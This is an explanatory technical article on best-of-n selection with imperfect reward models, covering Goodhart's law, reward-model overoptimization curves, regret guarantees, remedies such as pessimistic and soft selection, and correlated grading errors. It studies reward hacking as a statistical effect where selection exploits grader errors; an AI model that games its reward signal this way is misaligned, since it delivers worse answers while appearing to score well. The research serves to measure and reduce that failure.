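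These results did not require an unusual tail. The ranking accuracies in the table are near or below chance (50%), so an ordinary test on programming answers would have revealed the problem. Gui and colleagues found that low ranking accuracy was almost as good as their own measure of the top scores at predicting where fewer candidates would help, and the difference was within the margin of error.

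### A failure caused by the input format

PPE has only 32 answers per prompt, so the researchers also had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH and 1,319 easier school problems. Four reward models scored the answers. When a reward model saw both the question and the answer, accuracy never clearly fell as n grew.

They then showed the reward models only the answer. With one of them, Tulu-3 8B, accuracy on the MATH problems peaked at n = 4 instead of 64, and by n = 256 it had fallen by 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8). As the theory requires, the top-ranked 1% of answers also changed, from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate.

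Two further tests suggest that the missing question was not the cause. In one, the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted. In the other, they paired each answer with the wrong question. Neither produced a clear fall. In the earlier, failed test, the reward model had received the answer as if it were a user's message, which suggests that the unfamiliar format contributed. A developer could accidentally introduce the same fault when connecting a generator to a reward model.

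### Setting a limit on n

A developer with labelled answers can use the top-ranked answers to decide how many candidates to draw. Gui and colleagues split the PPE prompts into two halves. If the top four answers were worse than average in one half, they chose the n from 1 to 32 that worked best in that half and tested it on the other. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then swapped the halves.

Limiting n raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average over all 65 combinations, compared with always using 32 candidates, and by 9.2 points in the six programming cases. A softer rule, which gives high-scoring answers a better chance of being chosen without always taking the top one, did about as well. Much of the gain came from reward models for which the best n was 1, which in effect means not using them for programming.

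Finding the limit requires labelled answers, not just the shape of the scores. A measure of how far the top scores spread out predicted the failures worse than chance. This fits the theory, in which the result depends on whether the top-scoring answers are mostly right or mostly wrong.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists described this kind of failure long before researchers studied it in language models. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. His observation is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the law and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

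In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, explains two that matter here. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting on the measure also selects for error. Choosing basketball players by height alone is an example. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads to cases so unusual that the correlation no longer holds.

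*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two forms, causal and adversarial. In the causal form, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one need not change the other. In the adversarial form, someone deliberately games the measure.

The winner's overestimate in the normal model is regressional Goodhart. The essay calls this form the easiest to beat, because a Bayesian correction like Smith and Winkler's handles it. Extremal Goodhart, such as the fluent nonsense in the first example, is harder to anticipate because the grader may work well on all typical answers.

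*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found the same difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. With normal errors, the paper obtains only a very weak form of the law. When the errors have a power-law tail heavier than that of true quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

### The best-of-n curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated the scores from this "gold" reward model as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The smaller models then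 selected answers by best-of-n, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

They expressed the strength of selection as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much selection changes the probabilities of the generator's answers. For best-of-n they used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold reward over an unselected answer closely followed

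R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

Past the peak, the gain can decline very slowly as n increases, because d grows so slowly. If the peak is at n = 64, where d = 1.78, the formula still gives 87% of the peak gain with 1,000 candidates, and the gain disappears only at about 890,000.

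Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality declined less. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger generators gave better answers, but their size barely changed where quality peaked.

Gao and colleagues argued that regressional Goodhart could not explain the fall in quality by itself, since quality never falls in the normal model. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong selection picks answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, training might lead a reward model to score longer answers higher, even beyond the point where extra length helps.

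As they acknowledged, their argument does not rule out another explanation, that the errors are not normally distributed. The later theory shows that independent errors can cause a fall only if their density is not log-concave. Otherwise, the errors must depend on quality. The fitted curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The experiment also measures agreement with another reward model of similar design. If the two models make the same mistakes, the measured fall understates the loss in quality that people would see. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the gap between what human labellers choose and what people really want.

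### Heavy tails and the independence premise

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how the expected quality of accepted answers changes as a selector raises its minimum score without limit. They assumed that the score is quality plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, expected quality returns to the average for all answers. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. Neither theorem covers Laplace errors, but the plateau found by Gui and colleagues covers them when quality is bounded.

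Another of their theorems concerns training, where developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. If scores have a heavy tail, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty. To raise the average by about c or more, it gives a total probability of c/x to answers that score above some very high value x. As x increases, the penalty shrinks towards zero. The theorem does not assume independence, but it shows only that such models exist, and training may not find one.

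Kwa and colleagues then examined whether real reward models have heavy tails. The scores that Starling-7B gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores and found none high enough to cause the failure. If the tails are light and errors are independent of quality, the fall that Gao and colleagues observed should not happen. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspected that errors are related to quality.

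Adding candidates can make the choice worse even when the grader's errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the grader scores answers exactly unless they are within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2. As the score threshold rises, the expected quality of answers above it eventually falls back to the average, because the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers.

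The later results support this suspicion. Starling-7B, the reward model whose scores had looked harmless, lost 16.5 points in the programming test. The two studies used different texts, so this is not direct proof, but it is a good reason not to infer from a light-tailed score distribution that adding candidates is safe.

### Later tests of the decline

More recent work has found the decline in other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that standard best-of-n improves and then gets worse as n grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions, and reports that as n grew, best-of-n increasingly selected candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

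The decline does not always appear, however. In reward-model tests by Gui and colleagues, most curves did not clearly fall with up to 32 candidates on the public data or up to 256 in mathematics. The curves could still fall at thousands of candidates, which neither test could detect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment on a larger scale. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. They tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates and studied how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons in the training data, which the earlier study had not clearly established.

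As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M). This fitted much better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though for the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M). The pattern also held when added random noise changed about a third of the labels.

They derived the same relationship from a model in which quality is normal with standard deviation t and the training comparisons are the only source of information about it. If K is the KL divergence and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

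t √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

For small K, the bound grows with √K, which matches the initial rise that Gao and colleagues found. Beyond K ≈ ln(1 + 2pM), further selection cannot raise the bound, because the comparisons contain too little information to identify better answers. Since K is close to ln n − 1 for large n, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The bound explains why the gains stop but doesn't explain why quality then falls.

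## What best-of-n can guarantee with an imperfect reward model

The results so far depend on how quality and grading errors are distributed, which a developer rarely knows. A worst-case guarantee assumes only that the grader's average error is below some limit, and it bounds the loss whatever form the errors take. Two recent papers prove such guarantees for best-of-n, but one finds the method suboptimal and the other optimal because they define error and success differently.

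### Regret and coverage

A *policy* is any procedure that produces an answer to a prompt, such as the generator itself or best-of-16 selection from its answers. In this section, *regret* is the average true quality of a comparison policy's answers minus the average true quality of the selected answers. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, if an expert averages 0.9 and best-of-16 averages 0.7, the regret against the expert is 0.2. Unlike selection loss, which compares the selected answer only with the other candidates, regret also includes the loss from good answers that the generator didn't write.

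Selection can compete with a comparison policy only if the generator sometimes writes what that policy would write. The *coverage coefficient* C measures how rarely it does so. For each answer, divide the probability that the comparison policy gives it by the probability that the generator does, then average this ratio over the comparison policy's answers. A low C is good. (The coefficient is different from coverage in the earlier sense, the share of problems that at least one sample solves.)

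Suppose 1% of the generator's answers are right, and the comparison policy gives only those answers, in the same proportions. Each right answer is then 100 times as likely under the comparison policy, so C is 100. A pool of 100 candidates includes at least one right answer 63% of the time.

The *uniform* coverage coefficient is the largest ratio rather than the average, and it can be far higher. Suppose 99% of the comparison policy's answers come from a group that makes up half of the generator's answers, and both produce the answers within that group in the same relative proportions. The remaining 1% is a single answer that the generator writes once in 100,000 draws. The ratio is 1.98 for each answer in the group and 1,000 for the single answer, so C is about 12 but the uniform coefficient is 1,000.

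### When success means average quality

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from three premises. Scores and true quality lie between 0 and a known maximum, here 1. The squared grading error, averaged over the generator's ordinary answers, is ε². The comparison policy has a coverage coefficient of C. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is then at most

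C/n + ε√n

The first term covers the risk that no candidate is good enough, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers reward hacking and is derived as follows. Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n candidates, so it returns any given answer at most n times as often as the generator writes it. The reward model's average squared error on the selected answer is therefore at most nε², and its average error is at most √n·ε.

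For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the terms are:

| n | C/n | ε√n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 2,500 | 0.004 | 0.500 | 0.504 |

The table leaves out the constants, so only the pattern is meaningful. The sum is lowest at about n = 160, where it is 0.19.

The second term reflects a loss that can actually occur. Suppose one answer in 16 has quality 0.3 but the reward model scores it just above 0.5, while all other answers have quality 0.5 and are scored correctly. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05, but best-of-16 returns an overrated answer 64% of the time. Its average quality is therefore 0.13 lower than that of a policy that never writes such answers. The term ε√n allows for a loss of 0.20.

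With the best choice of n, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3) for a given C. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general, because for every n there is a case with a small C in which its regret is about that large. They also prove that if C is 16 or more, any method has a regret of at least ε√C/4 in some case. A different method comes within a constant factor of this limit. Best-of-n is suboptimal because its guarantee improves more slowly than the limit as ε shrinks. If a developer reduces ε to a tenth of its value, the limit also falls to a tenth, but the guarantee for best-of-n falls only to about a fifth.

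The result is better when the uniform coefficient is small. The first term then shrinks exponentially with n, so a developer needs fewer candidates and the grader has fewer chances to err. Right-or-wrong tasks fit this case. If a share p of the generator's answers is right and the comparison policy gives only those, the ratio is 1/p for each right answer, and the average and uniform coefficients are equal. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n then matches the limit up to a logarithmic factor. For graded quality, Huang and colleagues expect the uniform coefficient to be much larger than C, sometimes exponentially larger.

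### When success means winning comparisons

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replace all three measures.

- **Success** is the *win rate*, the probability that the selected answer is better than a random answer from the generator, with ties counted as half. Regret is the comparison policy's win rate minus the selector's.
- **Grader error** is the *pairwise error* δ, the probability that the scores and true quality disagree about which of two random answers is better. If only one of them has a tie, this counts as half a disagreement.
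- **Distance from the generator** is the *excess* at M, the part of the comparison policy's probability that goes beyond M times the generator's. In the example with ratios of 1.98 and 1,000, the excess at M = 2 is about 0.01, because only the rare answer goes beyond twice its usual probability.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is then at most

nδ + excess at n

The first term comes from the same count as before. Best-of-n returns each answer at most n times as often as the generator writes it, so disagreements are at most n times as common among the returned answers as among the generator's own.

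Sriraman and Block also prove a matching lower bound. Every method has a case where its regret is at least a constant times the smallest value, over M, of Mδ + excess at M. The proof assumes that no single answer has positive probability, an idealisation of long texts. The bound implies that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and they also show that no method can do as well with far fewer draws.

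### Why the two results are compatible

A selector can have a high win rate and still lower average quality. Suppose that on a ten-point scale, its answer is 0.1 points better than a typical one 90% of the time and 5 points worse otherwise. Its win rate is 90%, but average quality falls by 0.41 points. The win rate stays high because each loss lowers it by the same amount, however bad the answer is. The cases in which Huang and colleagues find best-of-n suboptimal depend on rare answers with a large effect on average quality. Sriraman and Block point out that such answers barely change the win rate.

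The two measures of grader error also differ. Adding 2 to every score greatly increases the squared error but leaves the pairwise error and the selected answer unchanged. If all answers are almost equally good, tiny errors can change their order substantially, leaving the squared error near zero and the pairwise error near one half. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average quality.

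In right-or-wrong tasks, the success measures rank methods the same way. The win rate is one half plus half the selected answers' gain in accuracy over the generator, so a 10-point gain in accuracy raises the win rate by 5 points. Both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for these tasks.

The pairwise assumptions fit conversation and creative writing, where developers train reward models on people's choices between two answers and report win rates. Average quality is the better standard where the size of a mistake matters, as in medical advice or purchasing decisions, so developers of those systems can't rely on the optimality result for win rates.

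Both guarantees are weak at ordinary error rates. In the normal model with t = s = 1, the grader misorders 25% of pairs, so nδ reaches 1 with four candidates and the bound guarantees nothing, even though every extra candidate helps in that model. The bounds rise with n because they cover the case where all the errors fall on the highest-scoring answers, and in that case adding candidates can make the choice worse. The best n depends on the grader's error and the generator's coverage, and both can differ from prompt to prompt.

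### Pessimistic selection

The remaining remedies keep the same grader and change how its scores determine the choice, whereas replacing the grader with a different model changes the errors. Huang and colleagues reach the limit with *pessimistic selection*, which separates n from the setting that limits reward hacking, which they call β.

1. The generator writes n candidates and the grader scores them.
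2. The method computes a cutoff λ such that the average of max(score − λ, 0) over the candidates equals β.
3. The generator writes a second batch. The method goes through it in order and accepts each answer above the cutoff with probability (score − λ)/(1 − λ). It returns the first answer it accepts.
4. If it accepts none, it returns one further answer without checking the score.

If four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, then β = 0.3 puts the cutoff at 0.27, because the scores exceed it by 0, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.63, which average about 0.3. An answer that scores 0.9 is then less than twice as likely to pass as one that scores 0.6. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the cutoff to 0.55 and makes the answer that scores 0.9 seven times as likely to pass as the one that scores 0.6.

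However large n is, no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the generator, so the guarantee doesn't depend on n once n is large enough. In the earlier example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.09, about half of what best-of-n achieves at its best n. Reaching this bound takes at least about 320 draws, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The right β depends on C and ε.

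On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of pessimistic selection did not fall. Pessimistic selection also reached a higher peak in several of their tests. However, Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments as mostly favouring best-of-n with a well-chosen n, because it was either more accurate or needed fewer samples. They also prove that pessimistic selection can do worse on win rate than their own simpler rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

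That rule keeps the top 1/M of the candidates by score and returns one of them at random. Its regret in win rate is at most about Mδ plus the excess at M plus 1/n, so extra candidates can't worsen the guarantee. With the earlier grader that ranks fluent nonsense in its top 1%, best-of-n quality peaked at 8.33 and fell to 2.60 with 256 candidates. With M = 10, the rule gives about 8.7 with 256 candidates, because only about a tenth of the candidates it keeps are nonsense. With M = 100 it would fail, because almost all of them would be nonsense. The rule also lowers quality when the grader is good. If this grader made no errors, the top tenth would average 9.5, compared with 9.96 for best-of-256.

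### Soft best-of-n and its tuning

*Soft best-of-n* picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(b × score). When b = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as b grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The table shows how likely three rules are to pick each of the four scores above. The figures for pessimistic selection are the probabilities the method aims for.

| Rule | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
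|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Pessimistic selection, β = 0.3 | 0% | 19% | 28% | 53% |
| Soft best-of-n, b = 3 | 7% | 16% | 22% | 55% |

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) bound how far soft best-of-n can move from the generator. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence is at most ln(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−b))), where b sets how strongly selection favors higher scores. This bound never exceeds b. With b = 3, the divergence stays below 3 for any number of candidates, while ordinary best-of-n reaches about 5.9 with 1,000. They find that soft best-of-n helps most when the grader is poor. With a good grader, it lowers quality by sometimes returning a lower-scoring answer.

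A developer still has to choose b, or choose n and keep the ordinary rule. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers an algorithm for both, HedgeTune:

1. Collect a sample of answers with both a grader score and a true-quality score.
2. Replace each grader score with its percentile among the generator's answers.
3. Use these pairs to estimate how expected quality changes with n or b.
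4. Choose the value at which a further increase stops helping.

For soft best-of-n, this is the b at which percentile and true quality have zero covariance among the answers the method would select. The algorithm also covers a variant that sets n to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, so the developer doesn't have to set b as well as n.

The paper tested the tuning on 60,000 answers to one prompt. The grader's scores were set equal to true quality, except in the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about 50 candidates on, soft best-of-n with the best b achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test with 800 prompts and small trained reward models, soft best-of-n reached the peak of the quality curve and avoided the later fall. When higher scores from a reward model meant lower true quality throughout, the best b was 0, which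 means ignoring the scores.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected quality has at most one turning point as the number of candidates grows. The theorem holds in the single-peak case that Gui and colleagues proved, but the HedgeTune paper states it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose that, going up the grader's ranking, 50% of answers have quality 0, the next 40% have 10, the next 9.9% have 0 and the top 0.1% have 10. Expected quality is 4.0 with one candidate, 6.1 with three, 0.7 with 30 and 6.3 with 1,000. An algorithm that looks for the point where quality stops changing could choose the number of candidates where quality is lowest, so a developer should check the whole curve.

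### Adapting to the score tail

Using one setting for all prompts may be too cautious for some and too aggressive for others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the setting to each prompt's top scores. The paper calls a tail heavy when many scores lie close to the maximum, which differs from the meaning of "heavy-tailed" errors in the previous section.

1. Scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and take the top K, where K is about √n.
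2. For each of them, divide the distance from the next score down, number K + 1, to the maximum by the candidate's own distance to the maximum. The average logarithm of these ratios is the tail estimate κ.
3. Compute α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ across prompts.
4. Draw a candidate with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1) × b × score)^(1/(α − 1)).

When α is near 1, step 4 is almost the same as soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the cautious end, the probabilities rise only linearly with the score, and there is no cutoff, unlike in the method of Huang and colleagues. With b = 3 and α = 2, the four scores in the table would have probabilities of 15%, 24%, 26% and 35%. If the five highest of 16 scores are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, κ is 1.8, and with κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.95, close to the cautious end. If they are 0.52, 0.51, 0.505, 0.50 and 0.49, κ is 0.04 and α is 1.27.

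Hsu and colleagues tested three generators and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with 1 to 1,024 candidates. They report that their method reached higher peak accuracy than a fixed cautious rule and, unlike best-of-n, did not decline afterward. They warn that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can be misleading when scores form several clusters.

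Gui and colleagues found a more basic weakness, which is that you can't tell from the spread of the top scores whether those answers are good. A perfect grader that gave many right answers nearly full marks would also produce a heavy tail in this sense, making the method needlessly cautious.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Reward models may be least reliable on answers unlike those they were trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* tries to detect such answers and lower their scores. The generator first writes ordinary answers to a set of training prompts. A small network then learns to predict the numbers that one of the reward model's layers computes for each answer. At selection time, the method subtracts a multiple of the network's prediction error from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest result. This rule has the same form as the noise penalty that Bax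 and colleagues proposed, but the network's error is only a guess at how unreliable a score is.

The network learned from GSM8K answers alone. The table gives accuracy on that benchmark and two others, first at the best n and then at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
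| Lowest penalty | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy with 512 candidates by 9.6 points, leaving it only 1.5 points below its peak. Predicting the reward model's own representation mattered, because accuracy with 512 candidates was at most 74.9% when the network learned to predict a random network's output instead.

On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the score worked best, so the penalty helped there largely by counteracting a poor grader. The method can reject an excellent answer because it is unusual, and it can't catch a mistake the generator makes often, since that mistake looks familiar.

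### Voting over resampled subsets

When the final answer is a number or a multiple-choice option, several candidates may give the same one. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) uses this agreement to make best-of-n less dependent on a single score. It draws thousands of subsets of m candidates from the n already generated, allowing repeats. The highest-scoring candidate in each subset counts as one vote for its final answer. The method returns the answer with the most votes and needs no further generation or grading.

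Suppose best-of-m returns the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. With enough candidates, a plurality vote among the answers from repeated best-of-m runs is almost always right. But if best-of-m returns the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote is almost always wrong, while a single best-of-m run is still right 30% of the time.

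The subsets have to be small. If m equals n, the top-scoring candidate appears in about 63% of subsets and wins every subset it appears in, so the result is the same as ordinary best-of-n. With n = 128 and m = 11, it appears in only 8%, and one overrated answer can't decide the vote. Small subsets are a disadvantage when right answers are rare and the grader is good, because most subsets contain no right answer. Rakhsha and colleagues found that m = √n worked nearly as well as the best m.

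Their method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and reward model. The largest gain on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was from 51.6% to 62.9%, with a Llama model and 128 candidates. Most of this gain came from voting itself, since a plain majority vote that ignored the scores reached 60.7%. Adding up the scores of the candidates that gave each final answer also reached 62.9%.

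*Best-of-Majority* uses frequency and score in the opposite order, for tasks that allow k submissions and count only the best one. It discards answers that appear rarely among the candidates, then submits the k highest-scoring answers that remain. Its regret bound includes a term proportional to ε√(C/k), so the grader's errors do less harm when k is larger.

### Which remedies need labelled answers

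Most of these remedies run without labels but have a setting that depends on how good the grader is.

| Remedy | What it needs for each choice | Use of labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned n or soft best-of-n | Scores | Setting n or b |
| Pessimistic selection | Scores and a second batch of answers | Setting β |
| Random choice from the top share | Scores | Setting M |
| Best-of-Tails | At least about 50 scores | Checking K, κ₀ and b |
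| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Access to the reward model's internal representation | Setting the size of the penalty |
| Voting over subsets | Final answers that can be matched | None |

Labels don't have to come from people. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* suggests calibrating once with a stronger judge that would be too expensive to use on every candidate. The resulting setting is only as good as that judge, and calibration won't reveal mistakes that the judge and the regular grader both make. A developer can use voting without labels, but needs some to check whether the most common answer is usually right on their prompts.

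## Four ways in which errors can be correlated

The normal model assumes that grading errors are independent of each other and of the answers' quality. Researchers use "correlated errors" for four departures from this assumption, one of which improves selection. A grader can make the same error on every candidate in a pool, or repeat its error each time it grades the same candidate. The candidates can be similar in quality, which leaves less to choose from. The error can also depend on how good the answer is.

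The table shows how each affects selection from 16 candidates with t = s = 1. The gain is the expected quality of the selected answer minus that of a random pick. All figures come from the normal model, not from measurements.

| What is correlated | Assumption | Gain | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Errors on different candidates | 75% of error variance shared | 1.58 | 0.39 |
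| Errors in repeated gradings | 50% of error variance persists, unlimited gradings | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Quality of different candidates | 75% of quality variance shared | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| Both quality and errors of different candidates | 75% of each shared | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Error and quality | Covariance of −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Every row follows from the same rule. Among candidates in one pool, the gain is eₙ times the covariance of quality and score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The winner's overestimate follows the same rule, with error in place of quality.

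### Errors that all candidates share

An error that shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, such as a judge's strictness, cancels in the comparison. If a share ρ of the error variance is common to all candidates, only the rest affects the choice:

gain = t² eₙ / √(t² + (1 − ρ)s²)

With ρ = 0.75, the gain rises from 1.25 to 1.58, the same as if the developer had averaged four independent gradings. The average overestimate falls to 0.39. However, the winning score still includes the shared error, which averages zero over many prompts but typically moves the score on a single prompt up or down by 0.87.

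The error cancels only if the same grader scores every candidate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. If a developer had each of these judges score half of a pool of candidates, Llama's half would have a 219-point advantage on average. The judges' correlations with the human scores, 0.50 and 0.53, do not reflect this gap.

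Testing candidates on the same questions also makes their errors similar, because an easy set of questions raises every score. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured this for eight configurations of one language model, which differed in their prompts and sampling settings. The candidates here are configurations, not answers, and the score is accuracy on a sample of test questions. With a budget of 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, the results in percentage points were:

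| | Same 64 questions for all | Eight separate questions each |
|---|---|---|
| Selection loss | 0.44 | 2.54 |
| Winner's overestimate | 3.53 | 21.41 |

Much of this difference arises because sharing lets each configuration answer eight times as many questions. With separate questions, the largest error among the eight configurations averaged 24.1 points. Eight times as many separate questions would reduce this average to about 24.1/√8 = 8.5 points. With shared questions it was 5.2 points, so the correlation accounts for roughly the drop from 8.5 to 5.2.

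Viakhirev and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other benchmarks and five sets of small classifiers. Sharing the questions lowered the overestimate in all nine cases but selection loss in only three. In five of the other six, every candidate was right at least 89% of the time. Several candidates would then often score eight out of eight, so tie-breaking may have decided the result.

They also prove how large the average of the largest error can be for any error distribution with mean zero. If all n errors have standard deviation s, the bounds are:

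| Dependence between errors | Bound | For n = 16, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | s√(n − 1) | 3.87 |
| No two errors negatively correlated | s(n − 1)/√n | 3.75 |
| Independent | s√((n − 1)/2) | 2.74 |

The last two rows don't show that positive correlation makes the overestimate worse, because the middle row also covers errors that are uncorrelated but not independent, and its worst case is of that type. Another of their inequalities accounts for the strength of the correlation by counting only how far each error lies from the pool's average error. For the shared errors above, it gives a bound of s(n − 1)√((1 − ρ)/n), which is 1.88 for ρ = 0.75, half its value for ρ = 0.

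### Shared errors in right-or-wrong grading

This cancellation fails when a grader only accepts or rejects answers. Its errors can only lower a right answer's score or raise a wrong answer's score, so no error shifts both scores by the same amount.

Suppose half of the answers to each prompt are right, and a verifier rejects all the wrong answers but also half of the right ones because it can't parse their notation. If it rejects each right answer independently, best-of-8 returns a right answer 93% of the time. If all answers to a prompt use the same notation, the verifier rejects either all the right ones or none. Accuracy then falls to 75%, because on half of the prompts the verifier rejects every answer and best-of-8 picks one at random.

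Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for this clustering in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, all written by a small Qwen model. The estimated correlation between verifier errors on two answers to the same problem was 0.53. At this correlation, averaging eight errors reduces noise only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, which matters for training methods that compare each answer with its group's average. The correlation was near zero for answers with units or percent signs and between 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, roots and intervals, which suggests that notation plays a part.

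But Xin warns that the estimate combines easy and hard problems. If a verifier errs more on hard problems, its errors cluster even when they are independent within each problem. The estimate also uses only the verdicts of rule-based programs and reference answers. Without human labels, it is hard to tell a verifier's error from a group of answers that are wrong, so 0.53 is weak evidence about how often real verifiers make the same error on a whole pool.

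### Errors that return when the grader tries again

A grading error has two parts. The *fresh error* is drawn anew each time the grader scores the candidate, for example because a language model's output is random. The *persistent error* is the same every time, for example because the grader overrates long answers or lacks a relevant fact.

If a share w of the error variance persists, the average of k gradings has an error variance of s²(w + (1 − w)/k). More gradings shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. For 16 candidates with t = s = 1, the normal model gives:

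| Gradings per candidate | Gain, all error fresh | Gain, half persistent | Overestimate, half persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 1.71 | 1.43 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

With only fresh error, two gradings per candidate already achieve what no number of gradings can exceed if half of the error persists.

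In the half-persistent case, a developer who uses the scatter among 16 gradings to estimate the noise level of their average would get 0.18. The true level is 0.73, because the scatter doesn't include the persistent error. The developer would then shrink the winner's lead over the average candidate by 3%, when the right correction is 35%.

Experiments do show a ceiling on the accuracy gained from repeated grading. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that grading 16 times instead of once raised a judge's accuracy on pairs of AI-agent runs from 74.7% to 77.4%. In the normal model, these figures imply that about 70% of the error variance is the same in every grading and that accuracy would level off at about 77.6%. If all the error were independent between gradings, 16 gradings would have raised accuracy to about 92%. The estimate is rough because the test used only 200 runs.

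*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested up to 64 judgments per mathematical proof. It set the rejection cutoff so that the judge rejected at most 5% of correct proofs. When the number of judgments rose from 16 to 64, the share of wrong proofs that one model rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of problems and stayed at 35.6% on another.

### Measuring the persistent part

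*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to differences between repeated gradings of the same answers, and the other 55.3% to real differences in quality. But an error that recurs in every grading would also add to the 55.3%. The test had only 29 questions, so even the 44.7% is uncertain.

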